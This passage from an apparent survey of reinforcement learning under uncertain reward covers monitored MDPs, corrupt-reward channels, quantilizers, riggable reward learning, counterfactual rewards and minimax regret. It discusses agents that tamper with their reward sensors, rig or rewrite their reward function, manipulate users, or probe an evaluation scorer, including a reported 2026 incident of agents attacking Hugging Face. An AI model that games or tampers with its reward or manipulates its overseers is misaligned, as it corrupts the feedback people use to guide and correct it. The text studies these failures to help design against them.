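A second method simulates whole runs with different query limits, in environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, and picks the limit that does best. Krueger and colleagues tested both methods over 4,096 episodes. The value-of-information method did better in an environment with a long unavoidable path that ends in a fork, while the simulation method did better in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. When the penalty for querying was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain,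 probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

### Planning to use the answer

Schulze and Evans point out that many standard exploration methods would never choose to observe a reward if doing so subtracted c from the agent's return. An optimistic agent assumes the best plausible rewards and acts as if it knew them, so it has no reason to give up c to see them. The same is true of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one reward function at random from its beliefs and acts on it. An agent that learns the value of each action from experience finds that taking an action and observing its reward is always worth c less than taking the same action without observing, so it learns not to observe.

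Schulze and Evans solve this in principle by making the agent's beliefs part of the state. Paying to see B then becomes an ordinary action that takes the player from a state of 30 percent confidence to one of certainty. This enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and a player who follows an optimal plan for it pays exactly when the information is worth the cost. The problem is usually too big to solve exactly, so Schulze and Evans adapt a tree-search algorithm, BAMCP. It repeatedly draws an environment from the agent's beliefs and simulates a possible future in it, then averages the results for each action.

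BAMCP is guaranteed to find the best plan with unlimited simulations, but in practice it queried far too little. To save time, it plays the later part of each simulation with a simple policy trained only on rewards the agent has seen through real queries. That policy ignores the rewards revealed by simulated queries. It might win ten out of ten simulated pulls on one arm and still be just as likely to choose the other. Queries therefore look useless in the simulations, so the agent doesn't make any, and the policy never gets the data it needs to improve.

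In their improved version, BAMCP++, the simple policy keeps learning during each simulation, so the simulated agent benefits from what it learns by querying. The algorithm also runs several simulations before deciding which branches to explore further, so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a query.

Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP and BAMCP++ on two arms that gave a reward with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of 0.5. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that knows the better arm, minus the cost of three queries. BAMCP scored closer to random play, and with 30 rounds it almost never queried. At 15 rounds, however, BAMCP++ wrongly estimated that not querying was better, even with 100,000 simulations. A query is worthwhile in such a short game only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain some.

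They also compared BAMCP++ on larger tasks with two simpler methods. One queries the reward on the first N visits to each state and action, and the other is an adapted version of the mind-changing heuristic. In the "late fork" tasks, the agent's only choice comes at the end of a path. In the "early fork" tasks, it comes at the start, so all later rewards matter. The table gives average total reward after subtracting query costs.

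| Task | BAMCP++ | First N visits | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ did worst on the early fork with 50 episodes, where it had to plan 250 steps ahead with the same number of simulations. The choice of tasks favored querying the reward on the first N visits, because the rewards were all about equally noisy. If some rewards were far noisier than others, no single N would suit them all.

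### A separate process that shows or hides the reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the current reward by taking a penalty. In practice, it may have to fetch a sensor or find a person before it can see the reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced monitored MDPs for such cases in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In a monitored MDP, a monitor shows or hides the environment's reward, and the environment and the monitor each have their own states, actions and rewards.

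For the cleaning robot, the environment state records which rooms are clean, and the monitor state records whether the supervisor is in the house. At each step, the robot takes an environment action, such as cleaning the attic, and a monitor action, such as calling the supervisor. The environment reward is the value of the clean room. The monitor reward might be −0.2 for disturbing the supervisor. The robot always sees the monitor reward, but it sees the environment reward only if the monitor reveals it. Its environment actions can also change the monitor state, for example if the supervisor follows it from room to room. The robot tries to maximize the discounted sum of both rewards.

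The standard theory assumes a truthful monitor, which never shows a wrong reward. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the monitor has one state and one action and always shows the reward. Active reinforcement learning is the case in which the only monitor actions are asking for the reward and not asking.

### Why optimism fails

Optimism is one of the most successful principles of exploration. The agent starts with a high estimate for everything it hasn't tried, goes where its estimate is highest, and lowers the estimate if the reward is lower than estimated. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how optimism fails in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which gives a negative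 reward.

Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large coin 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent needs one step to reach the left end and five to reach the right. The agent initially estimates that each coin is worth 1. After discounting, the left coin still looks worth 1 but the right coin only 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the agent goes left. If it could see the reward of 0.1, it would lower its estimate and go right next time. But the reward is not shown, so its estimate stays at 1 and it goes left in every episode, earning 0.1 each time instead of 0.66. It never presses the button because, by its estimates, doing so would only lower its return.

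Adding visible rewards elsewhere doesn't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. The agent could train a model to predict hidden rewards, but the model has to learn from observed rewards, and the agent doesn't collect those because its estimates are wrong.

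### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, counting both environment and monitor, and makes this its goal.
2. It divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the number of times the agent has tried the goal.
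3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best.

To reach its goals, the agent learns a separate *successor function* for each one, which predicts how often the agent will reach that goal, with later visits counting for less. The agent can learn this function by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this reward because it knows where it is and what it has done. In the corridor, the agent will eventually press the button and collect both coins with the monitor on, simply because it has rarely done so.

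Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries every combination infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. If M is the number of combinations, D is a limit on the expected number of steps to any goal, and b is the threshold, the expected share of time spent exploring after t steps is less than

(M × D / t) × (log t / b + 1).

With M = 100, D = 20 and b = 1, the bound exceeds 100 percent after 10,000 steps, so it rules out nothing, but it falls to about 3 percent after a million steps. The agent's behavior converges to the best policy if the monitor is truthful, every reward is visible in some situations, and the agent can get from any situation to any other, which means that no mistake is irreversible.

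The experiments combined several small grid environments with monitors of increasing difficulty. The simplest monitor randomly hid nonzero rewards half the time, and the hardest showed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs of each combination, only the proposed method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. Pure optimism performed best when rewards were always visible and the environment was deterministic, but it failed even with the simplest monitor.

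The algorithm needs a table for every goal, so 1,000 combinations require a million entries. It also spreads its effort evenly over all combinations, including those whose rewards it has already estimated well.

### When some rewards never appear

If a robot's supervisor never enters the attic, the robot cannot learn the reward for cleaning it, however much it explores. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the extreme case "hopeless", meaning that any policy could be the best one under some reward function that fits the agent's experience. This is the case, for example, when the monitor never shows any reward.

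In less extreme cases, the agent needs another standard of success. Kazemipour and colleagues consider the set of processes that the agent cannot tell apart and pick the one in which every reward the agent never sees has the lowest possible value. They call the best policy for this worst case *minimax-optimal* and treat it as the best achievable result. If the agent can see every reward at some point, the set contains only the true process, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

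In their example, an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure, but it can never see what is on the left. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. The agent assumes that the snake is on the left and takes the gold. It gets 0.9 less than it could have each time the treasure is there, but going left and finding the snake would have given it 10.1 less than the gold. An agent that maximizes expected reward would go left only if it thought the treasure was more than about 92 percent likely to be there.

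Assuming the worst is harder to justify when the worst is mild. If the left is worth either 0 or 1, the minimax-optimal policy still takes the gold, because 0.1 is more than 0. But taking the gold can earn 0.9 less than going left, whereas going left can earn at most 0.1 less than taking the gold. The policy also depends on the lowest possible reward, which the designer has to supply. If the designer knew that the left was worth at least 0.2, the agent would go left.

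Kazemipour and colleagues build their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, in three steps. They start with an optimistic agent that estimates the environment rewards, monitor rewards and transition probabilities from its experience. The agent increases each estimate by a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. For environment rewards, N counts only the visits on which the agent saw the reward. If the agent never sees a reward, the bonus for that reward never shrinks, so the agent keeps returning to look for it.

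The second step therefore replaces the estimate for any reward the agent has never seen with the lowest possible value. This stops the agent from returning endlessly, but it also discourages it from looking for rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to see.

The third step adds separate episodes in which the agent tries only to see new rewards. For each reward it hasn't seen, it calculates the highest plausible probability that another try would reveal it. After N failures, this probability is

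1 − exp(−β/N),

where β controls how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, the probability is 95 percent after one failure, 26 percent after ten and 3 percent after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest. In practice, the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they take up a shrinking share of training.

With high probability, the algorithm is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is of order

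S × A × H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where S and A are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows rewards 5 percent of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues prove for a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The rest of the bound is less informative about practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion, and their experiments used settings tuned by hand instead of those in the theorem.

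They compared the algorithm with the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues on 48 benchmarks. The new algorithm did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In another test, some rewards were never shown. The algorithm learned to avoid the cells with those rewards, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time. Giving it a correct model of that monitor in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30 percent on average.

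The older algorithm kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards, partly because it began with random guesses about rewards and never received evidence against them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also converge if it started with pessimistic guesses. The hidden rewards in the test were −10, the lowest possible value, so pessimistic guesses happened to be correct.

Both algorithms count visits to individual states, so they can't infer a state's unseen reward from the rewards of similar states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* replaces the counts with a learned function that predicts rewards in unmonitored states from rewards in monitored ones. A robot whose supervisor scores only the bedroom and kitchen could estimate what a clean attic is worth. If the owner cares about the attic for a different reason, such as the papers she keeps there, the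 estimate may be wrong, and the robot will never see a reward that corrects it.

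## Reward signals that are wrong or that the agent can influence

The monitor in a monitored MDP may hide a reward but never shows a false one, whereas real reward signals can be false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that discovers standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

### True and observed reward

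The paper defines a corrupt-reward MDP as an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but in state s the agent observes

observed reward = C(s, R(s)).

Where the sensor works, the corruption function C returns the true reward. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent knows which transition, true reward and corruption functions are possible, but not which ones are real. The paper measures performance by worst-case regret, which is the largest amount of true reward the agent could lose, across these possibilities, compared with an agent that knows the real functions.

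### Why more of the same signal does not help

Suppose the designer treats every true reward function and every corruption function as possible. Every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any agent could have, by the paper's no-free-lunch theorem.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot observes 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake. In one world, both observations are correct. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, and the sensor reports 0 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.6. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. As in the earlier example of two actions with opposite rewards, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.4 per step, the largest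 regret possible in either world. Its regret is therefore at least 0.2 per step in one of them.

This theorem is unsurprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The paper therefore makes the problem much easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state. It also assumes that good states are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

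Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. More surprisingly, a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward can do as badly. With n states, only two of them corrupt, both agents' regret can approach 1 − 1/n per step.

Suppose there are six states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent decides that state 6 is probably the best and stays there. But a fault that swapped the readings of states 1 and 6 would have produced the same observations. In that case, state 6 is really worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1, so the agent gets 5/6 less at every step than it would in state 1. With 1,000 states, the difference could be 0.999. Going back to check doesn't help, because the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, and a corrupt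 state gives the same false reading every time.

These are worst cases. If the agent gives the swap a probability of 1 percent, staying in state 6 has an expected loss of about 0.008 per step and is the best choice given the agent's beliefs. The theorem shows that the agent can't rule out the bad case with this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that the bad case is likely.

### Feedback about one state from another

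The robot could instead ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. The short circuit affects the sensor's reports in the shower, but not what the robot hears in the kitchen. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls such feedback decoupled. In each state s, the agent receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The report is blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. At most q states are corrupt, and only reports received in a corrupt state can be false.

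The paper proves that the agent can learn the entire true reward function if, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can receive reports about the state in some place that the designer knows to be safe, such as the laboratory.
- The agent can receive reports about the state in more than 2q different places.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two places are corrupt and the robot hears about the shower in five places, at least three of the reports are correct and agree. With only four places, two false reports could tie with two correct ones. When these conditions hold, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time.

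Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent, which observes only the reward of the state it is in, observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but if one reading is false, they could also be (0, 0) or (1, 1). If the agent instead receives information about both rewards in each state, and both times it receives (0, 1), then (0, 1) must be right, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

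The theorem gives little information about how long learning takes. In its proof, the agent moves at random, and the expected number of steps is at most 4D × A^(2D) × S³, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. With 25 states, 4 actions and D = 10, this bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps.

Careful human evaluations meet the first condition if people give them while the robot is back in the laboratory. Stories about what people value can meet the second, because the robot can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe almost any situation. Watching a person act is less reliable, because her actions mostly reveal what she thinks of nearby places.

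The paper illustrates this with two states, which we can picture as rooms. The person wants to be in the first room. When she is in the second room, she tries to leave and succeeds half the time, but the robot always misreads her action there as an attempt to stay. To the robot, she seems to be trying to stay and failing half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements, and the robot can't learn which is right from anything in the first room. If it thinks misreadings are rare, it concludes that she prefers the second room, and it stays there permanently.

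The assumption that errors depend on where the agent is fits faulty sensors much better than mistaken people. If the owner wrongly believes that acid is safe for a stone floor, she will say so in every room, and all the votes will agree on the wrong answer. The paper acknowledges that systematic human errors need a different analysis. The designer also has to know q, because no amount of feedback can distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every report is false in a consistent way.

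### Picking at random from the best-looking options

When nobody can supply such feedback, the agent can reduce its risk by acting as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

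A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that human traders make. A 10 percent quantilizer samples from the top 10 percent of this distribution, ranked by estimated value. It therefore takes any action at most ten times as often as the traders do. If one in a million of their trades causes a crash, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's trades will. Like the KL penalty discussed earlier, quantilization limits how far optimization can move the agent from its starting behavior.

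*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* adapts the idea to corrupt rewards. The agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Because good states are common, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the S states have a true reward of δ or more. At most q of the states it picks from are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

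δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)S)).

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt.

| Threshold δ | States above the threshold, at least | Chance of the corrupt state, at most | Regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.968 | 32 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A low threshold lets in too many mediocre states, and a high one leaves so few good states that the agent is more likely to choose the corrupt one. The best threshold is 1 − √(q/S), which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/S))². In this example the limit is 0.06, whereas the two earlier agents' regret could reach 0.999. The limit rises quickly with q/S, the share of corrupt states, to 0.19 if 1 percent are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 percent are.

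Randomness helps because a maximizer seeks out the highest observed reward, even when that reward is inflated. What the agent randomizes over also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally takes a random one will almost always end up in the corrupt state, because even its random actions mostly lead there. A quantilizer that picks randomly between the two states ends up in the corrupt one only half the time.

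The paper tests quantilizers on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and the remaining tiles are worth 0.1. The experiment compares quantilizers with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, and with a softmax version, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs. The last column shows the average a quantilizer would get by picking uniformly at random among the tiles above its threshold and staying there.

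| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers did about as well as expected from equal odds. With one goal tile they did worse, and the threshold made a large difference even though all three thresholds allow the same two tiles, so something other than the choice of tile must have affected these results. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The grid does not test the theorem's bound, because the theorem requires good states to be common and most tiles are worth only 0.1.

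In most real tasks, an agent cannot get much reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose between policies. Picking at random among the policies with the highest observed reward may not help, because they could all be routes to the same corrupt state. The paper therefore gives a version that picks among policies whose rewards come from different states. Its guarantee is often weak, because an agent that travels between rewards spends little time in any rewarding state. According to the paper, the algorithm also needs too much data, memory and computation to be practical.

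The paper gives only an informal estimate for the boat-racing game. Circling in the lagoon scored about 20 percent more than winning the race, so a quantilizer that gave up this extra reward could pick from a large range of winning policies. In other cases, the corrupt option may score far more than any uncorrupted one, and the agent would have to give up much more observed reward to avoid it.

### When the agent's actions affect what it learns

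So far, the corruption function has stayed the same whatever the agent does. But an agent may be able to change its feedback, for example by persuading the person who gives it. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. The incident illustrates the problem but does not test the theorems, which concern idealized agents.

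Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time. They define a reward-learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The agent chooses its policy to maximize

sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × [sum over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R(h)],

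where R(h) is the total reward that R gives to that history. The policy affects this value in two ways. It changes how much reward the agent collects, and it changes which reward function the agent ends up with.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

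A weaker condition concerns only the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, as predicted before the agent acts. The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change this average by choosing a different policy, and *riggable* if it can.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first answer is final. If the answer is "banker", becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, but if it is "doctor", becoming a doctor earns only 1. Whether the child can influence the process depends on what each parent would say.

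| What the child believes about the parents | Type of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the first case, asking either parent only reveals a fact about the family. In the second, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the average reward function is the same whomever the child asks. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career, and no fact about the family determines which answer is correct. In the third, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

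### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same average reward function after every history and therefore leads to the same best policy. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments and some odd reward functions. For example, when the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", its reward function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

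An unriggable process can still lead to unintended behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

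The partial converse implies that some uninfluenceable process would lead the agent to do the same thing. So even if an agent can't influence its reward function, the designer must still make sure the environment determines the right one.

### An agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues turn the parent example into a small grid. The father is one square west of the agent, and the mother is two squares east. Money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. Before asking either parent, the agent gives each reward function a probability of one half.

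Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". The standard agent, which uses the process unchanged, scores its plans as follows.

| Plan | Reward the standard agent expects | True reward if "doctor" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Go north without asking | 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Go south without asking | 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask the father, then go south | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

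The standard agent takes the money. It knows what its parents would say, but its reward function does not change until it asks, so it avoids asking. It expects a reward of 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function depends only on what the mother would say if the agent went to her. This agent knows that she would say "doctor", so it goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

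### Accepting a loss under every candidate reward

Suppose the agent knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The standard agent goes to the mother first and then to the money, which takes five moves and earns 9.5 under the banker reward. Going straight to the money takes one move and earns 9.9. Under the doctor reward, the detour earns −0.5 and the direct route −0.1. The direct route is better by 0.4 under both reward functions, but the standard agent takes the detour because it values reaching the money without asking at only 4.9. It would still visit the mother if doing so reduced its reward by up to another 4.6.

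Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when another policy is guaranteed to bring more reward under every reward function the agent could end up with. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it follows its best policy. An agent with a riggable process may not do it under the current reward functions, but the designer can always make it do so by replacing those functions with others, without changing the structure of the process. Riggability is therefore a flaw in the learning process, even if it does no harm with the current reward functions.

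The standard agent already knows the mother's answer and gives up reward only to make that answer determine its reward function, whereas the player with two arms gave up reward to learn something that could change her choice.

### Rewards that depend on what would have happened

The counterfactual agent uses a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's reward function becomes the one that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

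P(R | μ) = sum over histories h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent's actual policy does not appear in this formula. In the grid, the default policy is to go three squares east, so the mother's answer determines the reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent must maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If it must maximize whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must maximize the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a message, because the message isn't evidence of what someone else would have written.

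They trained both kinds of agent 1,000 times in each version of the grid. When the parents answered independently, the standard agent learned to ask the father, who is closer, and expected an average of 5.2. Its true average was only 2.45 if the mother's answer is taken as correct, because the parents disagree half the time and the agent then collects the wrong object. The counterfactual agent learned to ask the mother and averaged 5.0. When the parents always agreed, the two agents learned the same policy. These comparisons treat the mother's answer as correct because the default policy goes to her, so they can't show that the default policy was well chosen.

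### What the counterfactual method requires

The agent needs a causal model that predicts what people would have told it under the default policy. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the agent can learn such a model if the mechanisms that produce people's feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and the counterfactual world.

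The grid shows what happens if the model is wrong. Suppose the mother would say "doctor", but the agent gives "banker" a probability p. Going north to the money has an expected reward of 10p − 0.1, going south to the stethoscope 0.9 − p, and asking the mother first 0.5 + 9p. The agent goes straight to the stethoscope if p is below 4 percent, asks the mother if p is between 4 and 60 percent, and takes the money without asking if p is above 60 percent. If it takes the money, it has not manipulated anyone, but its true reward is −0.1, the same as the standard agent's.

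Asking the mother works here because her answer is what the default policy would have revealed. If a robot has spent months trying to influence its owner, her answer is weaker evidence of what she would have said without that influence. Her opinions may also change for good reasons during that time, and the robot would have to predict which changes would have happened anyway.

The default policy also has to be suitable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a default policy of going to the mother sends the agent to the money, and one of going to the father sends it to the stethoscope. The designer, instead of the agent, then chooses the reward function, perhaps without noticing. The default policy must also lead to some feedback. If nobody would have written anything in the envelope without the agent, the instruction leaves the reward undefined.

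Everitt and colleagues use a grid where the user wants diamonds but the agent's initial reward function favors rocks. The user corrects this function if the agent visits her, but the agent can also change it. A standard agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there predicts that she would have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. If its default policy were to stay away from the user, it would collect rocks.

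Another weakness is that the agent may ignore corrections that people actually make. Suppose the cleaning robot's default policy is to stay in its charging station. One day it knocks over a lamp, and the owner tells it to keep away from the lamps. She would not have given this instruction to a robot that stayed in its station, so a counterfactual robot has no reason to follow it.

The method also doesn't remove every reason to interfere with people. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence its reward updates is to learn more about what they would have been. This is often what the designer wants, but they note that an agent might also forcefully interrogate the user about her preferences. One assumption is that the agent's reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other people or machines can see it, the agent may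 want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

The agent can instead treat people's feedback as evidence about the reward they intend, as the Bayesian agents above do. This again depends on the designer's model of how people give feedback. The usual model of a noisily rational person does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent can't learn the model from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The counterfactual method avoids this problem because the agent can observe how people actually update its reward function.

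But it also requires designers to decide much more in advance. In the parent example, they have to define what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. They leave open whether some compromise could be nearly unriggable and still easy to modify.

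## Planning with several possible rewards and choosing what to ask

An agent that learns from feedback often can't narrow the possible reward functions down to one. It still has to act, and the best policy under one candidate can be poor under another. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing a policy while the reward is uncertain, and a way to judge whether to ask a question first.

### Three rules for choosing

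Suppose the cleaning robot has one day before its owner returns, and it can clean the attic, the kitchen, or some of both. It has two candidate rewards, one for an owner who cares about the attic and one for an owner who cares about the kitchen, and it gives the attic reward a probability of 0.8.

| Policy | Value under attic reward | Value under kitchen reward | Expected value | Worst value | Largest regret |
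|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 4 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward cleans the attic. The maximin rule selects the policy whose worst value is highest, and the minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under either rule, the robot cleans part of each room. A robot that optimizes the more probable reward won't do this, whatever the probabilities, because cleaning part of each room isn't the best policy under either reward.

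The expected-reward rule also picks the compromise if the probability of the attic reward is between 36 and 67 percent. The other two rules don't use probabilities, so they pick it even if the robot is 99 percent sure that the owner cares about the attic. Picking the compromise is then wasteful if the 99 percent is well founded, but it protects the owner if the number is a guess.

If the robot can ask the owner which reward is right, it earns 10 either way instead of an expected 8, so a reliable answer is worth 2. The answer would be worth 3.5 if the two rewards were equally likely, and 0.1 if the robot were already 99 percent sure.

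Maximin and minimax regret agree here because the best policy is worth 10 under both rewards. They disagree in the earlier example of gold worth 0.1 and an unseen reward of 0 or 1, where maximin chooses the gold and minimax regret chooses the unseen reward.

Maximin also depends on the zero point of each reward function, which feedback often doesn't determine. If we add 10 to every value under the kitchen reward, the ranking of policies under that reward stays the same. But the worst values of the three policies become 10, 0 and 7, so maximin switches to the attic. Regret compares two policies under the same reward, so the constant cancels out.

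Minimax regret requires the candidate rewards to share a common scale, because multiplying the kitchen reward by ten makes the robot choose the kitchen. Adding a policy that the robot would never use can also change its choice. If we add a reckless policy worth 20 under the attic reward and −100 under the kitchen reward, the largest regrets for attic, kitchen and both become 10, 20 and 13, so the robot switches from the compromise to the attic.

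### Minimax regret in a sequential task

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) apply the minimax regret rule to an MDP with known transition probabilities and an uncertain reward. They note that the statistician Leonard Savage originally suggested the rule but did not endorse it.

They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), which measure how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is then r · f, the sum of r(s, a) × f(s, a) over all states and actions. The definition has three stages:

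regret of f under r = maximum over policies g of (r · g − r · f)

maximum regret of f = maximum of this regret over all r in the feasible set

minimax regret = minimum over policies f of the maximum regret

If the minimax regret is 4, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 4, whichever feasible reward is true.

We can think of the calculation as a game against an adversary who picks the reward. Planning backward one step at a time would let the adversary pick a different reward at each step, which would make it too powerful. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two calculations. The first finds the best policy against a short list of rewards. The second searches the whole feasible set for the reward under which that policy's regret is largest, and adds that reward to the list.

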